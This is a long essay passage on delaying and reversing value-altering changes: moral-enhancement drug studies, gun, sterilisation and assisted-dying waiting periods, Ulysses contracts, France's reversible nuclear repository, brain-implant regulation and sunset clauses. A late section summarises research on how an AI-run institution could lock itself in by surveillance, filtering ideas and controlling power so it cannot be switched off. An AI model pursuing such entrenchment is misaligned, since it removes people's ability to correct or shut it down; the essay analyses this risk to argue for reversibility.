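The means that Persson and Savulescu hope for do not yet exist. Researchers have altered moral judgements in the laboratory, but the effects are short-lived and often not clearly improvements.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 175 healthy adults either a drug or a placebo, then had them trade money against mildly painful electric shocks, some for themselves and some for a stranger. People on the placebo gave up about 44p for each shock they spared the stranger and 35p for each they spared themselves. Those given a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant, gave up about 73p and 60p. Citalopram made people more averse to pain in general rather than less selfish. Levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, removed the extra concern for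 the stranger.

A 2010 study by Crockett and colleagues shows how hard it is to say what counts as moral improvement. Citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Harris and Sarah Chan replied that refusing to sacrifice one person may be the wrong choice if more people die as a result. A Kantian might welcome the drug's effect, while a utilitarian would want the opposite.

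Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues (2012) gave 36 white volunteers a placebo or the heart drug propranolol. The drug eliminated their unconscious racial bias, as measured by how quickly they paired faces with good and bad words, but left their stated attitudes unchanged. Olivia Choy, Adrian Raine and Roy Hamilton (2018) passed a weak current through the foreheads of some of their 81 participants and gave the others a sham treatment. A day later, those who received the current rated themselves 47% less likely to commit a physical assault and 70% less likely to commit a sexual assault in fictional situations. These ratings don't show that anyone became less violent.

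The evidence for ordinary teaching is comparatively good. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 university students to a class on the ethics of eating meat or one on charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. Among the students whose campus receipts were available, the share of food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. The effect was modest, but it extended to purchases, and students were free to reject the argument.

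None of the drug or stimulation studies tested for a change in how people form or revise their values, let alone a permanent one. Oxytocin did not reliably increase trust, and no clinic has a treatment that would meet the emergency Persson and Savulescu describe. For now, a moratorium on permanent moral enhancement would do little harm if research could continue, but it could do a lot if researchers found a method that worked.

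### Can delay spare the reforms?

Defenders of delay can accept most of this history and propose a narrower rule, under which society postpones only changes to how people form their values and lets reforms of practice go ahead if later generations can undo them. Under this rule, Parliament could have abolished the slave trade in 1792, because a later Parliament could have restored it, but Ruth's original implant would have to wait.

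Desegregation is a problem for the rule. It changed a practice, which school a child attends, but children also learn at school whom to respect. King thought that segregation gave white people a false sense of superiority and black people a false sense of inferiority. He described telling his six-year-old daughter that a local amusement park was closed to black children, and watching her begin to grow bitter towards white people. Ending segregation would change how a generation formed its values, as many supporters of desegregation hoped. An Alabama official in 1955 could therefore have cited the rule to ask for twenty years of study before schools were desegregated.

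The rule's other condition leads to a different result, because desegregation has proved partly reversible. Facing South reports that the share of the South's black students in majority-white schools had fallen to 23.2% by 2011, and the Civil Rights Project's *The Unfinished Battle for Integration in a Multiracial America* puts it at about 16% by 2021. In 1991, the Supreme Court had made it easier to end desegregation plans. Orfield and colleagues acknowledge that some of the decline reflects a fall in the proportion of students who are white, but they also found that segregation rose substantially in many large districts after the districts' desegregation plans ended.

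Nobody could reverse a child's schooling, whether she attended a segregated school or an integrated one. If officials had delayed integration to study it, segregated schools would have kept shaping her values in the meantime.

The rule also allows some changes it should stop. Compulsory sterilisation didn't alter how anyone formed their values, and later legislators could repeal the laws, but they couldn't reverse the operations.

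A better rule would postpone changes that leave people less able to reconsider, along with those that do irreversible harm to individuals. It wouldn't delay integration, which exposed children to people and views that segregation had kept from them. It would still delay sterilisation and Ruth's original implant. But somebody has to decide which changes reduce people's ability to reconsider, and in 1955 that might have been the same local authorities that ran the segregated schools. If they could also extend the delay whenever they liked, the rule wouldn't have helped the girl who started school that autumn.

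## Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is harder to abuse than an open-ended delay because it ends on a known date, and the person who has waited then decides. School boards in 1955 had no such date and could put off desegregation for as long as the courts let them. Laws already make people wait before they buy a handgun, have a publicly funded sterilisation or get a doctor's help to die.

### What a wait can do

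A fixed wait can let a passing emotion fade, give someone time to gather information, test whether her wish persists, and let other people object. All four effects help somewhat when the choice concerns her own values, but none works quite as it does for an ordinary purchase.

Almost all of this benefit remains, because emotions fade before the operation, while Ruth still has her old standards. Suppose her marriage has just ended and she asks for an implant that would weaken her attachment to other people. By spring her grief may have eased without it. But good resolutions fade too. A man who has finally decided to do something about his temper may change his mind by the third month, much as Heyrick feared that support for emancipation would fade.

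In three months Ruth can ask other patients about headaches and lost savings, but she can't find out which set of values she should use to judge the result. If her wish persists, that is good evidence that it didn't just come from a bad week, though it doesn't show that she will be better off.

Ruth's sister's objections could be useful if she has noticed, for example, that Ruth never mentioned implants until she met her new boyfriend. But the sister also likes Ruth the way she is, so Ruth should hear her out and be free to ignore her.

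### A few days before buying a gun

The best evidence that a waiting period can keep people from acting on an impulse comes from American gun laws. About 90% of suicide attempts with a firearm are fatal, compared with 53% of those by hanging, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, so someone who can't get a gun during a crisis is more likely to survive it. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that six states and the District of Columbia made all gun buyers wait as of January 2024, and that state waits range from 3 to 14 days.

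Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin published the best-known estimate in 2017, using changes in state waiting-period laws over time. They found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by 7–11%, or 22 to 35 deaths a year in the average state, as quoted in *Achieving health equity in US suicides*. A later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimates a smaller effect. From the fifth year after a waiting period began, it estimates that gun suicides were 2% lower, with a 95% range from 9% lower to 6% higher and a 71% probability that the laws reduced them at all. It estimates that gun homicides were 1% lower, with a wider range.

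A reduction of 7–9% fits both ranges, but the later range also includes no effect. A literature review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* rates the evidence on gun suicide as "moderate", which seems fair. Waits of two to seven days were apparently the most effective. That fits the idea that a suicidal crisis is often short, and it gives little support to a wait of three months. Police can also use the time to look for people buying guns for someone who isn't allowed one, so some of any benefit may not come from cooling off.

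### Thirty days before sterilisation

The US federal regulation *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* (eCFR) requires at least 30 days, and no more than 180, to pass between a patient's informed consent and a sterilisation paid for with federal money. The minimum falls to 72 hours for premature delivery or emergency abdominal surgery, but a woman who delivers early must still have consented at least 30 days before her due date. The State of Oregon's *Sterilization Consent Guide* explains that the rule doesn't cover operations that cause sterility but have another purpose, such as removing a cancerous uterus.

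Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, requires patients to wait between signing a consent form for sterilisation and having the operation. The country once sterilised people by force, so it is easy to see the appeal of requiring more than a signature obtained during labour. But many women want the operation just after giving birth, when they are already in hospital. To have it on her due date, a woman on Medicaid must have signed the form between roughly the 14th and the 36th week of pregnancy. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* points out that this requires access to prenatal care. Women with private insurance don't face the wait, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Pregnancy Experts Call for Medicaid Policy Change* (2021).

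Some patients who want sterilisation miss the operation because of paperwork. *Insurance status a barrier to desired sterilization* (Schwartz, 2019) describes a study of births at one centre, in which Medicaid patients who wanted sterilisation during a caesarean were less likely to get it than privately insured patients. The most common reason was a missing form.

Yet removing the wait may not help much by itself. In July 2020 West Virginia began using state money for operations that didn't meet the federal waiting period. Dotson, Pleasants and colleagues (2025), in *Medicaid policy change and the association between insurance and postpartum permanent contraception*, studied 423 patients at one hospital who wanted sterilisation after giving birth. In 2019, 55.0% of those on Medicaid had the operation before they went home, compared with 54.9% in 2021. The gap between them and other patients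 narrowed only because the other patients' rate fell from 73.3% to 68.3%. The sample is small and the pandemic fell between the two years, but the result suggests that hospitals turn women away for other reasons too, such as a shortage of operating rooms.

Researchers disagree about what happens to women who request sterilisation after giving birth but don't receive it. *One-year follow-up of women with unfulfilled postpartum sterilization requests* (Thurman and Janecek, 2010) reviewed the records of women who gave birth in San Antonio, Texas. According to HCPLive's *Illegal Immigrants and the Birth Control Barrier*, 46.7% of those with an unfulfilled request were pregnant again within a year, compared with 22.3% of those who hadn't asked for sterilisation.

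Newer studies haven't reproduced that gap. At a Philadelphia hospital, Godcharles, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, found that 91 of 223 requests went unfulfilled. Of the women with unfulfilled requests whom they could follow for a year, 7.1% became pregnant again, compared with 6.2% of women who had never asked. They note that most of the San Antonio patients were undocumented migrants, who probably had poor access to health care. *Reproductive outcomes of patients with unfulfilled postpartum permanent contraception requests* found that women with unfulfilled requests were less likely to become pregnant within 18 months than the comparison group (15.0% against 27.1%).

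The wait can still be harmful even if pregnancy rates are similar, because some women in the comparison groups presumably wanted another baby, while the women with unfulfilled requests had said they wanted no more. In Philadelphia, the women with unfulfilled requests were also less likely to be using contraception a year later (81%, compared with 90%).

The case for the wait depends on it preventing regret, and the evidence that it does is weak. *Poststerilization regret* followed 11,232 American women sterilized between 1978 and 1987. Within 14 years, an estimated 20.3% of those sterilized at 30 or younger had expressed regret, compared with 5.9% of older women. Among the younger women, regret was about as common in those sterilized later in the year after giving birth (22.3%) as in those sterilized immediately after (20.3% after a caesarean and 23.7% after a vaginal delivery).

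Nobody assigned these women to wait, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that a delay of a few months prevents regret. That isn't surprising, since a woman who regrets the operation at 38 because she has remarried would hardly have foreseen this with an extra month to think at 28. However, these figures leave out the women who changed their minds during the 30 days and were glad they had waited.

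### Shorter waits for the dying

Lawmakers have set shorter waiting periods for patients who have little time left. New York's assisted dying law, which took effect in August 2026, covers adults who have six months or less to live. Five days must pass between a doctor writing the prescription and a pharmacist filling it, according to Mondaq's *Governor Hochul Signs New York Medical Aid In Dying Act* (2026). CBS News' *Medical Aid in Dying law takes effect in N.Y* (2026) reports that the patient must ask both in writing and aloud and undergo a mental health evaluation. Nobody who would gain financially from the death may witness the request. Oregon requires fifteen days between two spoken requests but waives the wait for patients likely to die before it ends.

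Jersey's new assisted dying law requires a person's wish to die to persist. It calls for a "voluntary, settled and informed wish" and repeated requests, according to Mondaq's *Jersey Assisted Dying Legislation* (2026).

For cosmetic surgery, France requires fifteen days between the surgeon's written estimate and the operation, and the patient can't waive this period. Its length makes more sense if it depends on how much the patient loses by waiting, since a healthy person loses little in two weeks. If it were meant to match the gravity of the choice, it would be hard to defend making the wait for a facelift three times as long as the wait for a lethal prescription.

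### Two votes and an election

A cooling-off period can bring in new decision-makers. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must pass any constitutional change twice in identical words, with a general election in between. *The Instrument of Government* (Riksdag, 2024) also requires at least nine months between the proposal's first submission to the chamber and the election, unless five-sixths of the constitutional committee agree to an exception.

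A tenth of the Riksdag's members can propose a referendum on a pending constitutional amendment, to be held on election day. The referendum goes ahead if a third of the members vote for it. Voters defeat the amendment if a majority vote against it and the votes against exceed half the number of valid votes in the election. The Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), a notice about pending amendments, describes the purpose of the Riksdag's two votes on an amendment as protecting democracy and leaving time for reflection.

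The two votes can be less than six months apart. In 2026 the Riksdag passed amendments that, among other things, let the state revoke some dual nationals' citizenship. It voted first on 20 May and again on 11 November, according to Legit.ng's *Sweden Approves New Citizenship Rules Affecting People With Dual Nationality* (2026). The election between the votes probably matters more than the length of the interval, because voters can remove the people who approved the change. Voters also judge the change before it takes effect, so an amendment that would reshape schools or broadcasting can't yet have influenced them. Ruth has only the second protection, because no one replaces her as the decision-maker while she waits.

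A cooling-off rule for institutions can delay the correction of a mistake as well as the mistake itself, because the same procedure applies to repealing an amendment once it is in force. The Riksdag recently made both steps of this procedure harder. From April 2027, half of all members must support the first decision and two-thirds the second, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). At least 243 of the 349 members voted for this change in November 2026, enough to meet the new two-thirds requirement. A future majority that regrets an amendment will also need two-thirds support in the second decision to repeal it.

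### Ulysses contracts

A waiting period lets Ruth's later self make the final decision about the operation. In psychiatry, a Ulysses contract does the reverse and lets an earlier self bind a later one. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without following them. The crew must keep him there however hard he begs.

*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes the psychiatric version. While well, a patient agrees to involuntary admission or treatment during a future crisis, and she can't revoke the agreement once that crisis comes. A woman with bipolar disorder might sign one because she knows that when she is manic she spends her savings and sees nothing wrong with it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such agreements.

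The main dispute over self-binding directives is whether they can bind someone who can still decide for herself. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts that doctors would usually enforce while the patient is most likely still legally competent. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a more cautious model, in which doctors may enforce the directive only after finding that the patient has lost the capacity to make treatment decisions. This model is still hard to apply, because the directives are meant to allow treatment early in an episode, when it is hardest to be sure that the patient has lost capacity. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this difficulty as the main concern about the directives.

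Ruth could sign something similar, perhaps instructing her doctors to switch off the implant if she loses half her savings to fraud, even if she objects at the time. This would protect her if she no longer wanted to reverse the change, which a waiting period before the operation cannot do. But Ruth would probably still understand her situation after the implant had made her trusting, so under the cautious model her doctors would have to accept her refusal.

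Mania also ends, and the recovered patient can then say whether she is glad that her doctors overruled her. But Ruth's new outlook might last for life, in which case the contract would bind her permanently to her earlier wishes. A better version would allow a single month-long switch-off during the first two years. After that, the decision would be hers.

### A rule for Ruth's implant

A cooling-off rule for elective implants that alter mood or attachment could borrow from all of these laws:

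1. Three months must pass between the patient's first written request and the operation. The request lapses after nine months, so that a clinic can't rely on an old signature.
2. She consents three times: when she applies, halfway through, and in the final week. Each time she writes down in her own words what she hopes for and what would count as a bad outcome. If she doesn't come back, the answer is no.
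3. An assessor whom neither the clinic nor the manufacturer pays sees her alone. The assessor checks that she can make the decision and asks who else wants her to have the implant and what they would gain. The assessor can stop the process if she lacks capacity or is under coercion, but not because the choice seems unwise.
4. If she has a severe illness that other treatments haven't relieved, the wait falls to seven days, provided that two outside doctors agree that a longer delay would harm her. Because illness can distort the choice too, this exception covers only implants that doctors can switch off and remove.
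5. During the wait, the clinic and manufacturer may answer her questions but may not contact her to promote the implant, take a deposit or offer a discount that expires. The ban extends to their chatbots.

The length of a cooling-off period is a matter of judgement. A suicidal crisis may pass in a few days, but grief and depression often last for months, and Ruth needs time to find people who have had the implant for a while. A wait of several years would prevent more decisions that people later regret, but it would be close to a ban.

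The rule should apply to everyone, regardless of who pays for the implant. A public register should hold the consent forms so that nobody misses an operation because a form can't be found. The rule should cover implants based on what they do, not on their stated purpose. The sterilisation rule exempts operations with another main purpose. If this rule had a similar exemption, a clinic could avoid it by selling Ruth's implant as a treatment for mild insomnia.

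Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on whom it deters. In the earlier ten-year example, the implant has a 60% chance of being good, and adopting it at once is worth 20. Suppose a three-month wait leads Ruth to withdraw with probability p if the implant would be bad and f if it would be good. Waiting is then worth 19.5 + 39p − 58.5f. If p is 10% and f is 5%, waiting is worth about 20.5, slightly better than going ahead. If both are 10%, it is worth about 17.6, which is worse than going ahead. A wait therefore has to deter people who are making a mistake more often than people who aren't. Lost forms and inconvenient appointments don't do that, because they discourage both groups alike.

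### Pressure that outlasts the wait

Asking someone three times helps to filter out passing moods, but not an influence that is present every time. If Ruth's husband wants a wife who doesn't ask where he has been, he will still want one in three months, and the wait gives him longer to influence her. Her answers will be consistent, and under a rule based only on persistence, that consistency would count in favour of the implant.

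The assessor might catch this, since Ruth may admit in private that he has threatened to leave. A law could also forbid employers to ask for implants or to reward staff who have them. But some pressure doesn't come from anyone in particular. Suppose Ruth sells houses, half her colleagues have the implant, and buyers prefer agents who seem open and trusting. She asks for the implant because she is afraid of falling behind, and on the ninetieth day she is still afraid, with good reason. The assessor can confirm that nobody has threatened her, so the operation will go ahead on schedule.

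## Reversibility requirements for brain technologies and institutions

Suppose Ruth still wants the implant after three months, and the assessor finds no reason to stop her. If the operation turns out to be a mistake, the wait can't help her any more. A reversibility requirement might, because it would let her go ahead only if the clinic kept a way back open. The clinic will probably reply that its implant is already "fully reversible", which could mean almost anything. A requirement that a regulator could enforce needs four parts:

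1. There is a known way back. Surgeons have switched off or removed the implant in other patients and checked how far those patients returned to their earlier state.
2. Somebody is entitled to use it. Ruth can have the implant removed because she asks, whatever the manufacturer or her husband thinks.
3. The money and skill to use it will still exist. If the clinic closes, another surgeon can do the work and Ruth doesn't have to pay for it.
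4. It works for a stated period. A two-year guarantee is worth little on a device that she expects to wear for forty.

Pugh's full-blooded reversibility, in which people control when a change ends, covers the first two parts. The other two concern whether Ruth will keep the control she has on the day of the operation.

### A repository that has to stay reversible

France has put most of this into a statute, though for nuclear waste. It plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste in clay about 500 metres underground near the village of Bure, in a repository called Cigéo. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* (2016), which parliament adopted in July 2016, defines reversibility as a capacity of successive generations, who must be able either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reconsider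 earlier choices and manage the waste differently. This includes being able to remove packages already underground.

The repository must begin with a pilot phase, during which every package must be easy to retrieve and the operator must test retrieving some. The permit must set a minimum period of reversibility, which can't be shorter than a hundred years. Reviews must take place at least every five years. After the pilot, the government must present a bill that adapts the conditions for reversibility, and the regulator may not allow full operation unless the repository meets them. Only an act of parliament can authorise final closure.

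The law is clear about who may reconsider and for how long, but less clear about what they will be able to do. It provides for retrieval only in ways, and for a period, "consistent with the strategy for operating and closing" the repository. École des Mines de Paris (2026), summarising arguments from a survey about the project, lists the complaint that reversibility served to win public acceptance and that terms such as "adaptability" and "flexibility" have since diluted it. That seems a fair reading of the text, because three of the law's four components of reversibility are gradual construction, adaptable design and flexible operation, which mostly concern changing the plan rather than getting waste back out. A clinic could similarly call Ruth's implant reversible because it can update the software.

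The fourth component is getting the waste out. According to a 2026 report from the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, this requires strong, standardised packages with enough space around them for a machine to grip them, and storage tunnels that hold their shape for more than a hundred years as the clay slowly squeezes them. Robots would remove the packages, and might first have to clean corrosion off them.

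Funding is the weakest part of the repository's reversibility. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) puts the cost of the project at €33.36 billion and reports that there is no funding for retrieving waste packages. The nuclear safety regulator, ASNR (2025), also warned that some of the cheaper designs under consideration might make waste harder to withdraw, and so make the repository less reversible.

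The reviews also have an obvious flaw, since the operator conducts them. Anccli, which represents the local committees that monitor French nuclear sites, wants each review to cover all four components and compare the operator's predictions with what happened (Anccli, 2025). In September 2026 a public inquiry backed the project after receiving 1,528 contributions in favour and 1,548 against. According to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*, the inquiry's two reservations were that the reviews should go to parliament every five years and that the pilot should hold no more than 6,000 packages.

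Keeping the waste retrievable is itself dangerous. The Sénat report explains that the repository is safest once it is sealed and no longer depends on people to ventilate, inspect and repair it. Until then, a package could fall or a fire could start, and handling the packages exposes workers to radiation. Each step towards closure makes the waste safer but harder to retrieve.

Several associations challenged the law because it doesn't guarantee reversibility beyond a hundred years, after which later generations might be unable to undo a choice that had polluted their water. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, agreed in *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023) that lawmakers must protect future generations' freedom of choice when a measure could cause serious and lasting environmental harm. But it upheld the law. Parliament also wanted to avoid leaving the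 whole burden of the waste to future generations, and the court considered the pilot, the minimum period and the vote on closure sufficient safeguards.

The associations were right that the repository is meant to become irreversible in the end. But the law prevents closure by neglect, because a future parliament has to vote for it. The five-year reviews also happen whether or not anybody wants the waste returned. This would be useful for changes in values, where people may lose the wish to go back. A rule for Ruth's implant could schedule a review with an outside doctor, instead of waiting for Ruth to complain.

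### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people so often realize too late that they need to be able to reverse a technology. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many industries and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

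Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve this. He wanted decision-makers to admit their ignorance and favour options whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct easily. They would then have to keep looking for mistakes, since being able to correct a mistake doesn't help if nobody notices it. The French pilot phase follows this advice, and so would a trial of Ruth's implant with an off switch.

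The most correctable option isn't always the best one, which is a drawback of this advice. Nobody can undo a vaccination, but hardly anyone thinks that is a good reason to refuse one. Correctability matters most when people know little about a choice's effects and a mistake would last, as with a new device that alters how people form their values.

People whose implants made them less bothered about being cheated might see early evidence of harm and not care, whereas drivers who had come to depend on their cars could still see that traffic jams were bad. This is another reason for Ruth's written record and an outside reviewer.

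### Rules for brain devices

The period in which control is easy may be short. Smedley (2025) reports that investment in neurotechnology rose by 700% between 2014 and 2021. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, want governments to act before healthy people start buying brain implants. They expect later restrictions to face "immense hurdles", as restrictions on smartphones have. Smartphones were a harder case than the one Collingridge's dilemma describes. Nearly everyone had one before researchers understood what particular apps do to attention and other mental capacities, and the research is still inconclusive.

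Bublitz and colleagues propose three measures for implantable non-medical devices. Companies would have to put any such device through a "mental impact assessment" before selling it. A moratorium would halt sales until a working assessment and suitable regulations exist. Non-medical implants for children would be banned unless shown to be largely free of risk.

The assessment would look for harm to thinking and emotion during ordinary use of the device. Clinical trials often miss subtle changes, so Bublitz and colleagues suggest adding detailed interviews about what users experience. Some effects appear only when many people have a device, so the assessment would need to continue after launch. The European Union already requires makers of non-invasive brain stimulators for non-medical use to analyse psychological risks and long-term changes in brain function, and to reduce both as far as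 possible.

This would give Ruth much better information than a brochure. But the proposal concentrates on what a device does to its users, and a reversibility requirement would also need measurements from after researchers switched it off. If volunteers became more trusting within a month, researchers would need to check how many had returned to their old level a month after the current stopped, and how many after a year. Assessors would also have to decide what counts as harm. A panic attack clearly does, but they will disagree about whether to record an adverse effect if volunteers start lending money to their cousins.

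Bublitz and colleagues accept that it may take years to meet the conditions for lifting their moratorium. They see no pressing need for these devices, so they think the delay would do little harm. They hope to learn from patients with medical implants but warn that the results may not apply to healthy consumers. Healthy volunteers would therefore have to try the devices at some point, which the moratorium allows because it covers sales rather than research.

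They argue for a stricter rule for children because children's brains are still developing. Reversibility is another reason. A surgeon might be able to remove an implant from a sixteen-year-old who had worn it since she was eight, but she could not relive those eight years without it.

The main international standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal but isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains. Its strongest provisions concern consent. Employers may use neurotechnology only with workers who have opted in, and those workers may opt out at any time. Consumer products such as earbuds with neural sensors should have an opt-out that is easy to find and use.

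The Recommendation is more permissive on enhancement. Bublitz and colleagues say that enhancement was one of the main disputes in the negotiations and remained unresolved. The Recommendation asks governments to make sure that their rules on enhancement don't worsen inequality, cause discrimination or compromise human dignity. It is firmer on children, and says that healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance.

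UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions published a summary of the Recommendation in 2026, and the summary does not mention reversibility. The closest it comes is the right to opt out. That may be enough for a headset, which a worker can take off, but opting out of an implant could mean brain surgery. A right to stop using a device also does not guarantee that its effects will stop, as shown by the dystonia patients who kept their improvement without any current.

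### When the maker closes

Companies that make implants sometimes fail. Second Sight, a Californian firm, sold a retinal implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. More than 350 people had one. The firm stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the following year, as Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. Users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. If an implant failed, they had to choose between leaving it in the eye and having another operation.

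Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When the company, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the device, but she had to have it taken out. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, who interviewed her, reported in 2023 that she felt she had lost part of herself.

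Her doctors knew how to remove the implant and had the means to do it, so the technology met the reversibility requirement. The requirement still failed to protect her, because someone else's bankruptcy determined when it was removed. The entitlement in the second part of the requirement should therefore belong to the patient and include a right to refuse reversal. Bublitz and colleagues make a related argument about ownership. The abolition of slavery established in law that nobody can own another person's body, and they think this principle should extend to devices that have become part of a body. They worry that companies might charge a monthly subscription to keep an implant working.

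A right to keep a device is of little use without batteries and repairs. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main code for research on people, sponsors and researchers should arrange in advance for participants to keep receiving a treatment they still need after a trial. But a sponsor that goes bankrupt can't pay for the treatment it promised.

Suppose a thousand people have Ruth's implant, and removing one costs £30,000. In a normal year ten people ask for removal, and the manufacturer can easily afford the £300,000. If the manufacturer collapses, four hundred might ask at once, which would cost £12 million when the company has no income. It would be safer for the manufacturer to pay £12,000 into an independent fund each time it sells an implant. Regulators could also make it deposit its designs and software with a third party and use standard connectors, so that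 another firm's battery would fit. This would make implants more expensive and might keep small companies out. In their assessment, Bublitz and colleagues also see this danger if companies alone have to pay.

### Laws that expire

A constitution's drafters can decide how hard it will be to change, and some try to make parts of it permanent. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. Honduras's 1982 constitution barred presidents from serving again and forbade anyone to amend that rule. The country's Supreme Court nevertheless set the rule aside in 2015. The decision mainly helped the sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández, who won a second term in 2017.

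A law with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes renewal clauses and suggests a term of perhaps 20 years, or one that ends after a certain amount of computation. If AI systems were doing most of a society's thinking, far more might change in 20 years than Jefferson had in mind.

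What happens at the deadline varies a good deal.

| Measure | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British income tax (1842) | Three years | Parliament still renews it every year |
| UK Prevention of Terrorism Act (1974) | Six months | Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law took over in 2001 |
| Reserved parliamentary seats for disadvantaged castes and tribes in India (1950) | Ten years | Parliament has extended them every decade, most recently to 2030 |
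| US ban on some semi-automatic weapons (1994) | Ten years | Congress let it lapse in 2004 |
| Expiring surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act (2001) | Four years | Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and let the last ones lapse in 2020 |

Five famous laws can't show how often sunset clauses work, but they suggest that governments routinely renew laws they want to keep when they can easily find the votes, and that a law is more likely to lapse when its opponents can block renewal. American states have more experience. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years. Several later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and abolished few important agencies.

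Renewal isn't necessarily a failure. India's parliament may have extended the reserved seats because they were still needed. But a law that shapes values poses a special problem because the people who vote on renewal may have grown up under it. If a government adopts a new school curriculum for twenty years, many of the voters who judge it will have studied it. China's province-by-province textbook reform suggests a partial remedy. If some regions keep the old curriculum until the deadline, the country will still have voters who weren't taught the new one, and their views can be compared with those of voters who were.

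Temporary terms can also make an agreement easier to reach. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries joined under interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He thinks the interim arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to take part. He finds temporary commitments most compelling where nobody yet knows what the right decision would look like, such as on the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources.

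### When an AI enforces the constitution

The Honduran case shows that even a legally irreversible clause depends on people. Judges can reinterpret it, soldiers and officials can refuse to enforce it, and the people who believed in it eventually die. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain how an institution run by artificial general intelligence could remove each of these obstacles to permanence.

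AI systems could do all the work such an institution needed to survive, so it wouldn't need officials who might disobey. Besides having the original AI check later ones, as in MacAskill's version, the institution could run many copies with slightly different histories and follow the majority, so that random errors cancelled out. If certain ideas tended to make its systems doubt the founding principles, it could keep those ideas away from them. In the extreme case, it might stop all progress in philosophy. A dominant institution could also watch everyone closely enough to prevent a rival from forming.

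Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this would be technically possible. Their argument assumes that someone learns how to give an AI the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. The most durable version of such an institution would also need overwhelming military and economic power. They don't argue that people would choose to build one, and they think perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that its founders couldn't change.

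The same reliability could also help keep an institution reversible. An AI that faithfully enforced everything in a constitution would also enforce a clause ending its own authority after twenty years, and unlike a president, it need not want to stay in power. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the goals that an AI could preserve. An institution with that goal would protect the procedure by which people change their laws, without fixing what those laws say. The danger is that the founders may make a mistake that no one can correct. If the AI misunderstands the expiry clause, or the founders leave it out, people could no longer escape the constitution by refusing to enforce it or by reinterpreting it, as they did with earlier ones.

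A reversibility requirement for such an institution would therefore have to cover the AI that enforces the law as well as the law itself. A right to switch off the AI would be of little use if the AI also controlled the electricity and nobody had tried to switch it off for fifty years. Several separate bodies could hold the power to suspend it, and they could practise doing so, as the operator at Bure has to practise retrieving waste.

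### Should a ban on slavery be reversible?

Some commitments seem better the harder they are to undo. If every major law expired after twenty years unless renewed, a determined minority might be able to end a ban on slavery by blocking the renewal vote. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

One reply is that a ban on slavery keeps more choices open than it closes, because slavery takes away a person's power to reconsider almost anything about her life. John Stuart Mill argued on this basis that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up the very freedom that justified letting him choose. A reversibility requirement is meant to protect people's ability to change course, so it need not make slavery easy to restore.

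That reply works well for slavery but less well for most other commitments, because almost any movement can claim that the law it favours protects freedom. A second, more general reply is that a law can be very hard to repeal without being impossible to repeal. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, has no expiry date, but two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states could remove it. Nobody expects this to happen, and making it impossible would add little protection.

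It would also help people who are confident and wrong. In March 1861 two-thirds of both houses of Congress approved a different amendment, named after Representative Thomas Corwin, which would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot. Its supporters wanted to protect slavery permanently, four years before the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it.

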